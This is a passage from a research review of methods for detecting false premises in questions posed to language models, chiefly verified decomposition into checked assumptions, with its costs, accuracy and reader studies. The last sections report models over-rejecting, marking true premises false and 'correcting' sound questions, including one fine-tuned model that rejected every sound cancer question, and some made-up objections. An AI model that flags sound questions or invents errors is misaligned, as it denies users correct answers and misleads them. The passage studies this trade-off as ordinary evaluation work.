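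Llama 3 70B gained more than GPT-4o did. With evidence and GPT-4o's assumptions, it improved by almost 8 points on both CREPE and FalseQA and nearly caught up with GPT-4o. Part of that gain came from using the implicit assumptions GPT-4o had found. When Llama generated its own, its gain over direct prompting fell from 7.8 points to 1.4 on FalseQA, but it kept most of its gain on CREPE.

With evidence and GPT-4o's assumptions, the smallest models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) all did better than with direct prompting on (QA)² and FalseQA, but worse on CREPE. When Mistral did both steps itself, its F1 on CREPE was 32, well below the score for never flagging anything.

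Better evidence would help more than any of these changes. With evidence that people had written or found, GPT-4o's decomposition reached 83.81% on (QA)², 10 points higher than with retrieved sentences. Direct prompting rose to 85.96%, so it still scored higher.

With a single retrieved sentence, decomposition with GPT-4o scored 68% on (QA)², 48% on CREPE and 65% on FalseQA. The scores on CREPE and FalseQA were well below those with no evidence, and five sentences were not enough to make up the difference. One sentence chosen for the whole question will often not address a particular assumption, and the model may have treated the missing information as a contradiction. The scores were still rising between five and ten sentences, the most that Wang and Blanco tried, so more sentences might have raised them further.

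### What does it cost?

Wang and Blanco count the tokens, or short pieces of text, that a model reads and writes for each question. Direct prompting without evidence takes 151 tokens, and ten sentences of evidence add 304. Generating the assumptions adds 51 tokens and checking them adds another 51, along with 4.7 extra queries. For comparison, o1 used 568 additional tokens per question, at five times GPT-4o's price, and a direct explanation took 121.

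The same paper also reports an overhead of 33% more tokens and 3.7 times more queries. Those figures seem to exclude the step that generates the assumptions.

Even the higher count is probably far too low. The prompt for generating assumptions is more than 200 words long with its examples, so a count of 51 tokens can't include it. Each check reuses the direct prompt and also needs the evidence. If every check repeats both, 4.7 checks take about 2,100 tokens, nearly five times as many as direct prompting with evidence and several times as many as o1 used. Decomposition might still cost less than o1, given the difference in price, but only slightly less.

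Waiting time is less of a problem. No check depends on the result of another, so a system can run them all at once.

### Where the idea came from

In 2021, Kim and colleagues noticed that Google answered "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" with Thomas Edison, who was not a linguist. They proposed a system that would check a question's presuppositions one by one. Wang and colleagues, who trace the approach to this proposal, compared several methods of this kind and found that they reject many true assumptions when the checking is weak.

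Their system used grammar rules where Wang and Blanco use a language model. Certain words signal a presupposition. A question that begins "which linguist" presupposes that some linguist did what the question describes, and a possessive presupposes that the owner has the thing owned. A program then used a template to turn each signal into a statement. Of 162 statements that one of the researchers checked, 83% were valid presuppositions. Most of the rest were ungrammatical, and some were nonsense, such as "Bachelor" has "degree", which the program derived from "Bachelor's degree".

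Rules like these find only what the wording signals. For the question about bald people and beards, they would produce only a true statement and miss the asker's misconception. A language model improves the procedure mainly by finding misconceptions that the wording doesn't signal.

The checking step worked poorly in 2021. The best method tested classified 79% of presuppositions correctly, compared with 78% for always giving the more common answer. Kim and colleagues then gave the presuppositions and the results of the checks to an existing question-answering system. Its accuracy at recognizing unanswerable questions rose from 69.5% to 70.3%, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

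Their user study had a clearer result. It asked what people would prefer if the system worked perfectly. Five raters at Google compared four kinds of reply to 100 unanswerable questions, two at a time, for 3,000 judgments in all. One question was "where can i buy a japanese dwarf flying squirrel". The four replies were:

- a bare statement that the question is unanswerable;
- the same statement with the failed presupposition as the reason, namely that the system could not verify that anyone sells the animal;
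- the same statement with a random sentence from a related Wikipedia article as the "reason", here about the squirrel's length and its gliding membrane;
- the answer of a search-based system of the time, which for this question was about a garden gnome and eBay.

The raters preferred the reply that named the failed presupposition to each of the others, most clearly to the bare statement. The random sentence was included to check whether people simply like longer replies, and the comparison effectively ruled that out.

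But two of the three alternatives were weak, giving no reason or an irrelevant one, and the researchers had polished the winning replies by hand. Nobody compared a list of marked assumptions with a fluent direct explanation, which is the choice that matters now. The study shows that people want to know which assumption failed, but it doesn't show that a list is the best way to tell them.

Kim and colleagues also had their system reply that it *could not verify* a presupposition, rather than that the presupposition was false, because the system consulted only one Wikipedia article. Later designs dropped this wording. Wang and Blanco's checks allow only true or false, so an assumption that the evidence doesn't mention must be labeled one or the other.

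### Translating the question into logic

In *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) replace the list of sentences with a logical form, a relation followed by the things it relates. In their example, a question about whether the last *Lord of the Rings* film was nominated for the Academy Award for Best Director becomes Nominated(film, award). A program searches a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts stored as subject, relation and object, for the entries that match most closely. A language model then judges whether the question conflicts with those entries. If it does, the program adds a note that the question contains a false premise and passes the question and the note to the model that will answer.

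Logical forms are easier than ordinary sentences to match with a database, which improved the detection of false premises. With the best search method on one dataset, the system caught 94% of false premises, up from 89%, and its false alarms on sound questions fell from 13% to 1%. On FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, false alarms fell from 39% to 16%, while the share of false claims caught dropped by only two percentage points.

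However, these tests have little to do with false premises in the sense used for the San Andreas question. The first dataset consists of yes/no questions, such as whether Hercules is a cast member of a *Lord of the Rings* film. Someone who asks this isn't assuming that he is, so "no" is a complete answer.

For the first dataset, the rates for direct prompting and for the best search method may not come from the same test, so comparing them also requires caution. The direct prompting rates are consistent with each other only if about 14% of the questions had false premises, while the search method's rates are consistent only if about 86% did.

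Qin and colleagues then tested whether the note improved the final answers of six models. Their system had the highest accuracy or tied for it with every model, at 89.5% to 95.2%. However, the percentages are all consistent with a test of 105 questions, which would make its lead over the best simpler method at most three questions. With GPT-4o-mini, a general warning that the question *may* contain a false premise did just as well.

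The note also doesn't name the false premise, and finding it is the hardest part. Like GPT-4o in the test of direct explanations, the model that answers has the information that something is wrong but still has to find the error. The program could easily include the conflicting database entry in the note, which would show the model where to look.

A later system, DEDUCE, does pass on that information. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, split the user's input into atomic claims much as Wang and Blanco do, then add a second check for pairs of claims that contradict each other. The model receives a summary of what is wrong, where and why before it plans its answer. The contradiction check is useful when the facts are private. If someone mentions their only child and later that child's brother, no search can establish which claim is wrong, but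 they can't both be right. A perfect truth check would make the contradiction check unnecessary, because it would find at least one false claim in every contradictory pair.

### Questions that carry no presuppositions

Splitting a statement into questions can bring the false premise back in. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, give the example "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". A model that breaks this claim into questions may ask which Bollywood film won the Oscar in 1928, which is itself a false-premise question, since the first Oscars were in 1929. They therefore add a step that rewrites each question so that it takes nothing for granted:

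1. Was there an Oscar in 1928?
2. If there was, did a Bollywood film win it?
3. If one did, which?

A reasoning model then reads the claim, the evidence and all the questions, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The same problem applies to checking claims, as here, and to answering users' questions. On Wang and Blanco's list, "The San Andreas Fault has erupted during a known time" can be true only if the fault can erupt. That dependence is safe because the list includes the assumption separately.

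Roy Dipta and Ferraro's full results don't support their claim that removing presuppositions "consistently improves performance across all settings". Most of the gain came from splitting the claim into questions. On a set of 5,073 biomedical claims, QwQ-32B scored 72% to 78% on its own, depending on the prompt, and 77% to 78% with the questions. Rewriting the questions to remove presuppositions added at most one more point. On claims from Wikipedia, the rewriting lowered the score with two of the three prompts for both QwQ-32B and OpenAI's o4-mini. It helped o4-mini most on a sample of 300 biomedical claims, by 1 to 4 points. On FEVER, where the average claim is eight words long, there was little to split, and neither step helped.

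The rewriting may not have worked well. Roy Dipta and Ferraro did not check by hand whether the new questions were free of presuppositions, and their printed examples show that some were not. One rewritten list still includes a question about what causes a hormone disorder in a group of patients, alongside a question about whether those patients have the disorder. The lists also became long. In that example, 5 questions grew to 20, and the reasoning model skipped several before reaching the wrong verdict.

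Two of their other measurements are directly relevant to Wang and Blanco's design. The first is coverage, which Wang and Blanco could not measure for their own lists. Using a dataset of Wikipedia claims that lists the parts of each claim, Roy Dipta and Ferraro had a model judge whether the questions covered each part. The questions covered about 89% of the parts and left the rest unchecked.

The second concerns checking each item separately. In one experiment, a model answered every question individually before the reasoning model gave its verdict. This lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, by up to 3 points. Roy Dipta and Ferraro suspect that mistakes in the individual answers carried over into the verdict. Unlike a reasoning model, a logical AND can't overrule an answer that looks wrong.

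## Is a verified decomposition easier to check, and is it more accurate?

A list of marked assumptions should be easier to check than a paragraph because a reader can look up each item separately, but no published study appears to have tested this with readers. Lists are not clearly more accurate than direct explanations. A rough like-for-like comparison suggests they may be right more often on the Reddit questions in CREPE, but not on the artificial questions in FalseQA. A list can also leave out the asker's mistake even when every mark is right.

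### The case for checking one statement at a time

The direct explanation about horses and glue contradicted itself, so a reader has to notice the conflict and work out which claim matters for the question. A list could instead separate the two claims: people once made glue from horses (true), and they have stopped (false). Each claim is either true or false, and the reader can check it separately. If one label is wrong, the reader can see which one and keep the rest.

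A decomposition can also cite evidence for each item. According to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), professional fact-checkers want automated explanations to be replicable, to cite the evidence for a verdict and to state what is uncertain or missing.

Askers know what they assumed, so they can check without a search whether an explanation attributes the right belief to them. The failed explanation about glaciers attributed to the asker the belief that *all* the lost ice refreezes. The asker could easily reject that belief if it were a separate item on a list, but it is easier to overlook in a paragraph of true facts about climate change.

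The argument is weaker when the paragraph is short. Wang and Blanco's examples lead models to write one sentence for the false premise and one for the correction, which a reader can check fairly easily. GPT-4o's lists average 4.7 items, so a reader who checks every item has more to look up. A list saves work mainly for a reader who checks only the items marked false, or only those that look doubtful.

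Research on peer review offers some evidence that single statements are easier to judge. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) studied reviewers' criticisms of research papers. People's verdicts on a criticism differed when it mixed true and false premises or when a false premise was only implied, because they weighed the premises differently. The researchers therefore had graduate students rate 1,748 premises one at a time.

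GPT-5's agreement with these experts (F1) was 0.22 on whole criticisms and 0.37 on single premises. It rose to 0.48 when a criticism counted as wrong if any of its premises was false. Part of the rise to 0.48 may be an artefact, because more criticisms count as wrong under this rule and F1 tends to be higher when there are more errors to find.

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models rank sound statements about a paper above mistaken ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. GPT-5.5 scored 81 on single premises that people had written out, but only 60 on whole comments by human reviewers. The gap overstates the benefit of splitting comments into premises, because the comments came from a different set of reviews and their errors included poor judgment as well as wrong facts. Both studies used models as the checkers, so the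 results may not carry over to a person reading a list.

### How accurate are the marks?

Wang and Blanco tested the marks on the same 300 questions they had used for direct explanations. Two graduate students labelled each assumption as true or false, using web searches or any other method, without considering the question it came from. They discarded a question if they could not give its assumptions a valid label. This left a benchmark of 1,006 assumptions, 534 false and 472 true.

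The discarding may have removed many hard cases. The 1,006 assumptions would average about 3.4 per question across 300 questions, well below GPT-4o's usual 4.7. At 4.7 per question, they would cover only about 214 questions, which would mean the students discarded more than a quarter of the 300.

The students' agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.84 on (QA)², 0.67 on CREPE and 0.81 on FalseQA, compared with 0.65, 0.68 and 0.73 for the graders of direct explanations. Kappa depends partly on how evenly the labels divide, so the students' higher values on two datasets do not by themselves show that single assumptions are easier to judge. With a nearly even split between true and false, the students' values imply that they disagreed on roughly 8, 16 and 9 assumptions in every 100. The graders disagreed on an estimated 10, 14 and 6 explanations in every 100, which is no worse overall, but their task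 was easier in one respect because they could see the dataset's answer.

Compared with the students' labels, the method's marks were right most of the time:

| Dataset | True assumptions marked true | False assumptions marked false | "False" marks that were right | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (QA)² | 81% | 92% | 81% | 0.86 |
| CREPE | 88% | 88% | 88% | 0.88 |
| FalseQA | 72% | 96% | 84% | 0.87 |

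(Wang and Blanco print the 92% as 9.92, an obvious misprint. A value of 0.92 fits their other figures.)

The overall scores are too close to rank the datasets, but the errors differ. On FalseQA, the method caught nearly every false assumption but also rejected more than a quarter of the true ones. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency in other models, even when they gave the models the assumptions. On (QA)², about one in five of the assumptions marked false were true, so correcting the asker would have been a mistake.

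### A like-for-like comparison

On CREPE, the F1 of 0.88 is not directly comparable to GPT-4o's accuracy of 0.67 for direct explanations, because F1 was measured on single assumptions, while accuracy was measured on whole explanations, which failed if they contained any false claim. A wrong mark is also a false claim, because it either presents something false as true or denies something true, so under the same rule one wrong mark should fail the whole list.

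Wang and Blanco do not report how many lists were entirely right, but their figures allow an estimate. If each mark is right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then a list of *n* assumptions is entirely right with probability *p*ⁿ. For an average list with 87% of marks right, this is

0.87^3.35 ≈ 0.63.

So about 63% of the lists would be fully correct. With 4.7 assumptions per list, the figure falls to 52%.

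The errors are probably not independent, because all the items on a list share the same evidence and some depend on others. A model that marks "the San Andreas Fault can erupt" as true is likely to mark "the San Andreas Fault has erupted" as true too. When the same number of errors falls in fewer lists, more lists are entirely right. The number of entirely right lists can vary widely, from lowest if every error falls in a different list to highest if the errors are concentrated in lists where every mark is wrong. The table assumes that each list has 3.35 items.

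| Dataset | Marks that were right | Lists entirely right, if errors are independent | Possible range | Correct direct explanations (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (QA)² | 86% | 60% | 53–86% | 86% |
| CREPE | 88% | 65% | 60–88% | 67% |
| FalseQA | 87% | 63% | 56–87% | 93% |

The method most plausibly helps on CREPE. If errors are independent, the list does about as well as a direct explanation (65% against 67%), and it would do better if errors were modestly clustered. This makes sense for questions with implicit premises, because writing out what the asker might believe gives the model something definite to check. On (QA)², the list could match the direct explanation only if errors were extremely clustered. On FalseQA, even the most favourable figure is below 93%, although sampling error could explain a gap that small.

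The comparison is biased against the list in two ways. The prompt for direct explanations revealed that the question had a false premise, but the prompt for checking assumptions did not. A list also makes more claims than a two-sentence explanation, and a wrong mark on a side issue may do little harm.

But the comparison also favours the list, because a list can be entirely right without naming the asker's mistake. The students judged only whether each assumption was true, not whether the list included the false premise the dataset's annotators had identified. A direct explanation that omitted that premise would have failed.

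### The assumption that never gets listed

Checking a list of assumptions can expose a false premise only if the premise is on the list. A list like the one about ice cubes and icebergs, where every assumption was marked true, suggests that the question is sound and that the next step is to answer it. A poor direct explanation at least contains a specific claim that something is false, which the asker can dispute.

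The benchmark may exclude this kind of failure. It uses only questions that Wang and Blanco's approach had correctly flagged, and it is unclear from their description whether the flagging used decomposition. If it did, every list in the sample had at least one item marked false, unlike the one for ice cubes.

Wang and Blanco could not measure recall for the generated assumptions, and studies of ordinary text give only a rough idea of how much splitting leaves out. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared how ChatGPT and people split 277 sentences into claims. ChatGPT produced the same number of claims as people for 211 sentences, more for 48 and fewer for 18 (6%). The questions in Roy Dipta and Ferraro's test missed just over a tenth of the parts of each claim. Both studies used claims stated in the text, and unstated beliefs, like the one behind "Why can bald people grow beards?", are presumably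 much easier to miss.

Asking for longer lists would catch more of these beliefs, but it would also attribute more beliefs to people who don't hold them. Song and colleagues had GPT-5.5 split review comments into explicit and implicit premises, then had another model check each premise against the paper. In a sample of false alarms on reviews of language-technology papers, 58% came from the splitting, where a premise added to, redirected or blurred what the reviewer wrote. On machine-learning reviews, a prompt that produced shorter lists and left out premises the reviewer had not stated raised the score from 61 to 69. That test included only 46 comments with errors, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

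Ryu and colleagues used logic to find missing premises. Their system splits a criticism into premises and a conclusion, and a model translates these into formal logic. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas mechanically, checks whether the premises imply the conclusion. If they don't, the model revises the list of premises, for up to ten rounds in total. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, every final list passed the logical test, and people rated the lists 4.5 out of 5 on average for faithfulness to the original criticism.

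A question has no conclusion to prove, but some questions imply one. Someone who asks why bald people can grow beards may find it surprising that they can. The conclusion that this is surprising doesn't follow from bald people's lack of head hair without an extra premise, such as that people who can't grow hair on their heads shouldn't be able to grow it on their faces. That premise is the misconception, so a logical check might require adding it to the list. The check would not show whether the asker believed it.

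### When does splitting a text help?

Researchers have studied the same idea more extensively in fact-checking, where a system splits a claim into atomic claims and checks each one. The main reason for splitting is that support for some parts can hide an error in another. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that a prime minister announced a $50 billion stimulus and that unemployment fell to 3.8%. Evidence for the stimulus does not confirm the unemployment rate. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in an error analysis that systems accepted multi-part claims on partial evidence when the splitting step had not separated the parts.

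The results are nevertheless mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024), whose fact-checker Wang and Blanco used for comparison, found that GPT-4's accuracy barely changed when it checked atomic claims instead of whole ones. The accuracy of specialized fact-checkers rose in some cases and fell in others. Splitting claims multiplied the time and cost by two to four, so the paper recommends against it until it clearly improves accuracy. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) attributes the inconsistent earlier findings partly to text length and the strength of the checker.

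In Song and colleagues' work, the benefit of splitting depended heavily on the strength of the checker. Jev is a cheap model that estimates the probability that a statement holds in a document, instead of writing text. On reviews of language-technology papers, it scored 50 on whole comments, no better than guessing, and 63 after GPT-5.5 had split them. GPT-5.5 itself scored 63 with or without splitting. Similarly, Wang and Blanco found that Llama 3 70B gained much more from decomposition than GPT-4o did when both had retrieved evidence. Splitting seems to bring a weaker model closer to a stronger one's performance but to do little for the stronger one.

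Evidence is the other condition. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, took 399 complex rumours from Twitter and split them into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part as true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news articles that supported the label. The model Qwen3-14B then judged whether the whole rumour was true, with different information:

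| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and its evidence | 0.56 |
| Parts with human labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Parts with human labels, each with its own evidence | 0.63 |
| Parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.55 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, each with its own evidence | 0.60 |
| Parts with the model's own labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.43 |

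The last two rows apparently come from a smaller test set, so they are best compared with each other. Splitting claims clearly helped only when the parts had reliable labels and their own evidence. Performance fell sharply when the model's own labels came with the same evidence repeated for every part. Repeating the evidence without any labels lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69 on a large general fact-checking dataset, but made no significant difference on claims about COVID-19.

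This is a concern for verified decomposition as Wang and Blanco designed it, because all of a question's assumptions share the same evidence. The shared evidence may partly explain why decomposition added so little to GPT-4o's accuracy once evidence was available. A separate search for each assumption is the obvious improvement to try. It would also strengthen the argument that a verified decomposition is easier to check, because each assumption would come with evidence chosen for it.

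Some lists also distract the checker. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims about numbers into yes/no questions made verification worse, mainly because some questions drew the model's reasoning toward side issues. Several attempts at verifying the whole claim already covered its different aspects without the split. A list of assumptions has the same weakness if most of its items are facts that nobody doubts.

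### Do readers check explanations or trust them?

A decomposition that is easier to check is useful only if people check it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people correctly judged whether claims were true 59% of the time when they saw only the claims, 74% when they also saw an explanation by ChatGPT, and 73% when they instead saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia with the claims. The explanations were faster to read than the paragraphs.

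That average includes many correct explanations. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* summarizes earlier research in which readers given a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers given nothing, and retrieved passages were safer.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked a model's answers against a full document, and some also had an explanation or a selection of passages. Both aids made checking more efficient without reducing accuracy. But compared with people who had only the document, those with an explanation relied on the model more, and those with passages relied on it less.

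Readers do not trust explanations blindly, but they report using them only slightly more often when the system is right than when it is wrong. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants reported using the explanations 55.5% of the time when the system was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

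*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether a justification helps people catch errors. Nineteen undergraduates judged whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. Their accuracy was 83.6% when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. With about 150 judgments in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reasoning helped.

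The same researchers then used models as raters to test many more justifications. They sorted the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the justification. Their measure is the average, over the four groups, of the share of answers that raters judged correctly with the justification:

*v* = ¼(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄).

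Equal weights prevent a rater from scoring well by accepting every answer from a model that is usually right. Guessing scores 0.5.

Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to score lower, mostly because raters were worse at judging their wrong answers. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to spot. Information from outside the justification, such as the result of a fact-check or a comparison with other attempts at the same problem, helped the raters, but changing the justification's style did not.

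If this result also holds for people, breaking a paragraph into a list would achieve little by itself. Any benefit of a verified decomposition would have to come from the separate check of each assumption and the evidence behind it. A list that a model wrote and marked in one go, without evidence, might look just as orderly but be no more useful than a paragraph.

None of these studies gave readers marked lists of assumptions. Akhter and colleagues leave open whether verdicts on separate parts help human fact-checkers or just give them more to think about. The 2021 user study by Kim and colleagues measured which replies people preferred, not whether they caught mistakes. Song and colleagues came closer by simulating a person who reads the three most suspicious comments on each paper. This person would find an error in 40% of the papers that contained one if the system split the comments,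 compared with 29% if GPT-5.5 judged them whole. Their system also shows which premise looks false, but they did not test it with real readers.

A proper test would give some readers a marked list and others a direct explanation of the same false premise, then measure how many errors each group caught and how long it took. The lists would need both right and wrong marks. The most revealing cases would be lists like the one about ice cubes and icebergs, where readers must notice that something is missing.

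## Does checking every assumption make models reject true ones?

Checking every assumption often makes models reject true ones. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of handling false premises and found that the methods that caught the most false premises also tended to do worst on sound questions. They over-rejected, meaning they marked true premises as false and "corrected" sound questions. Over-rejection was severe for small models and for medical questions, but slight when a strong model answered ordinary questions from Reddit.

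### How the comparison worked

Wang and colleagues used four collections that contain both false-premise questions and sound ones: (QA)², CREPE, Syn-QA² and the newer version of Cancer-Myth. Syn-QA² consists of pairs of questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Swapping one name in a true fact produces false-premise questions such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" For the newer version of Cancer-Myth, Zhu and colleagues added 150 questions that physicians had confirmed contain no false premises.

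The methods fall into five families:

- The model answers directly, with no mention of false premises.
- A single prompt asks the model to look for false premises. In one version it must point out any errors before answering. In another it first decides whether the question has a false premise, then either explains the premise or answers.
- A program called GEPA tunes the prompt. A model criticizes replies to training questions and rewrites the instructions, and the program keeps the versions that work best.
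- The model splits the question into premises and checks each one, as in a verified decomposition. *PreWoMe* is one of three variants.
- The researchers change the model itself, either by training it on sound and false-premise questions or by switching off the attention heads linked to false premises in Llama 2.

The tests covered Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. Most methods ran with no evidence, with the four most relevant passages, and with every passage collected for the question. Gemini could also search the web.

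Gemini 3 Flash graded all the replies, including its own. For false-premise questions, it used the five-point scale on which a 4 or 5 requires a clear correction. For sound questions, the scale was reversed, so a normal answer earned 5 and a reply that claimed the question had a false premise earned 1. Three graduate students also graded a sample of 150 replies, and Gemini passed a statistical test of whether it could replace any one of them. The sample excluded the cancer questions because grading them takes medical expertise.

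### Catching more false premises, answering fewer sound questions

The trade-off is clearest on Cancer-Myth. This table shows Gemini's results without evidence on 100 questions of each kind, counting a grade of 4 or 5 as a success.

| Method | False premises corrected | Sound questions answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 97% |
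| Point out errors before answering | 54% | 73% |
| Split into premises and check each | 57% | 68% |
| Turn into a statement, then split and check | 84% | 58% |
| *PreWoMe* | 88% | 62% |
| Decide first whether there is a false premise | 92% | 5% |
| Prompt tuned on false-premise questions only | 97% | 25% |

Zhu and colleagues found the same problem when they tuned prompts with GEPA. The tuned prompts raised accuracy on their false-premise questions to 80%, but the models then reported false premises in 41% of the questions that had none. Performance on other medical benchmarks also fell by a relative 10%.

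The methods differ in skill as well as in how readily they object. The prompt tuned on both false-premise and sound questions corrected almost as many false premises as the instruction to point out errors first, but spoiled far fewer sound questions (3% versus 27%). A developer who tests only on false-premise questions would miss that difference and choose the prompt in the last row.

Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B extra training on false-premise questions from Cancer-Myth and sound questions from another dataset, because Cancer-Myth has no model answers for its sound questions. The trained model rejected all 100 sound cancer questions, probably because it had learned that questions about cancer always contain a false premise. Switching off the attention heads changed almost nothing, which is not very surprising because the heads came from experiments on a different model.

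For a verified decomposition, the most useful comparison is between answering directly and splitting the question into premises. With web search, Gemini did as follows:

| Questions | False premises corrected: direct / split and check | Sound questions answered normally: direct / split and check |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | 30% / 67% | 100% / 63% |
| Syn-QA² | 89% / 93% | 91% / 76% |
| (QA)² | 84% / 89% | 100% / 91% |
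| CREPE | 71% / 73% | 100% / 96% |

On the two collections of real questions, splitting neither helped nor hurt Gemini much, but it hurt some of the small models far more. On (QA)², with no evidence, splitting raised the share of false premises that Llama 3 8B corrected from 45% to 65% but lowered the share of sound questions it answered normally from 84% to 11%. On CREPE, the other three small models corrected no more false premises by splitting than by answering directly, and answered fewer sound questions normally. Gemma was worse on both counts.

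### Why the checks reject true premises

A decomposition can fail because the model lists the wrong premises or because it marks them wrongly. To separate these causes, Wang and colleagues gave the checkers correct lists of premises. The Cancer-Myth lists contained 100 false premises and 116 true ones, and the Syn-QA² lists contained 300 of each.

| Checker and evidence | Cancer-Myth: false caught / true accepted | Syn-QA²: false caught / true accepted |
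|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 93% / 33% | 92% / 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, four passages | 95% / 27% | 95% / 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, all passages | 98% / 25% | 95% / 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96% / 31% | 94% / 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 97% / 22% | 96% / 23% |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 94% / 42% | 95% / 44% |
| Llama 3 8B, all passages | 100% / 16% | 99% / 13% |

The high scores for catching false premises mean little by themselves, because a model can get them while rejecting most true premises. Without evidence, Llama rejected 96% of the false premises in Syn-QA² but also 77% of the true ones. Gemini with web search accepted the most true premises there, 76.3%, and rejected 93.7% of the false ones. On Cancer-Myth, every checker accepted less than half of the true premises, and a version of Llama 3 specialized in medicine accepted at most a third.

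Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject premises they can't prove. The prompt makes this more likely because it allows only "true" or "false", with no option like the "could not verify" in Kim and colleagues' system.

The Cancer-Myth figures probably overstate the checkers' errors. In one sound question, a pregnant woman has breast cancer and her oncologist strongly recommends ending the pregnancy. The premise listed for this question is that terminating a pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment. That may be right for this patient but is doubtful as a general rule, and the checking prompt includes only the premise, not the question. One of the researchers wrote these premises, and no physician checked them one by one. The true premises in Syn-QA² are better evidence because they come directly from a database.

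Errors can also arise before the check, when the model lists the assumptions. Gemini rejected 93% of the false premises on Cancer-Myth when the researchers supplied them, but it corrected only 57% when it had to write the list itself. Evidently, its lists left out some of the false premises or stated them in a milder form that could pass the check.

More evidence did not reliably help. Four passages made all four small models better at accepting true premises in Syn-QA², but on Cancer-Myth only Llama improved clearly. Giving the checkers every passage usually undid the gain, probably because much of the text was irrelevant. Gemini did worse with retrieved passages than with none. Even with web search, it accepted only 7 more true premises out of 300 than it did from memory, which could be chance.

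Gemini rejected more true premises when it reasoned before marking them. Its acceptance of true premises on Cancer-Myth fell by 9 to 12 percentage points, depending on the evidence. On Syn-QA², it fell by about 15 points with retrieved passages and hardly changed otherwise. Gemini caught about as many false premises as it did without reasoning. Reasoning raised overall accuracy in the tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues, but a model asked to judge a single statement true or false may use the extra thinking to look for exceptions.

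### Does the tendency depend on the instruction?

Wang and colleagues cite Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, for the finding that models tend to reject premises whether or not they are true, but Wagner's results are more mixed.

Wagner tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones from CREPE. With an ordinary prompt, neither model explicitly contested any premise. Wagner then added an instruction to point out what was wrong *if* the question contained a false assumption. Llama contested 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound questions. Qwen contested 76% and 78%, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. Some of the objections were made up, such as "Neosporin is not an antibiotic".

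But when Wagner asked five models outright whether a question rested on a false premise, they mostly said no. On average, Qwen2.5 7B gave sound questions a 93% probability of being sound and false-premise questions 84%. The same model called nearly everything sound when asked for a verdict but contested about three quarters of everything when asked for corrections. According to Wagner, the instruction changes how readily the model objects without improving its knowledge of which premises are false. *PremiseSQL* found something similar in much newer models, which accepted far fewer sound questions when the prompt said the questions were flawed.

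Wagner also tried to supply the missing judgment from inside the model. A probe, trained on the model's internal activity while it read questions, ranked a random sound question above a random false-premise one about 70% of the time. The model's own verdicts managed at most 67%. Wagner then gave the corrective instruction only for the 35% of questions that the probe rated most suspicious:

| Policy | Llama 3.1 8B: false / sound contested | Qwen2.5 7B: false / sound contested |
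|---|---|---|
| Instruction for every question | 74% / 57% | 76% / 78% |
| Instruction for a random 35% | 26% / 20% | 27% / 27% |
| Instruction where the probe is suspicious | 42% / 14% | 41% / 16% |

Wagner writes that this roughly triples the precision of Llama's challenges. By the usual definition, precision rose much less, from 56% to 75%. That improvement meant missing more than half of the false premises. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

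A justified objection can still contain a wrong correction. An automatic comparison with CREPE's own corrections confirmed only 53% of Llama's explicit objections to false premises, although the comparison probably missed some that were right but worded differently.

### Why a longer list makes it worse

Under the AND rule, one wrong rejection is enough to flag a sound question. Suppose that a sound question rests on 4.7 true assumptions, the average length of the lists in Wang and Blanco's work, and that a checker accepts each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that the question passes is

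0.9^4.7 ≈ 0.61.

A checker that accepts 90% of true assumptions would therefore wrongly flag 39% of sound questions. To pass 90% of sound questions, it would have to accept almost 98% of true assumptions. At the 76.3% that Gemini reached on Syn-QA² with web search, only 28% of sound questions would pass.

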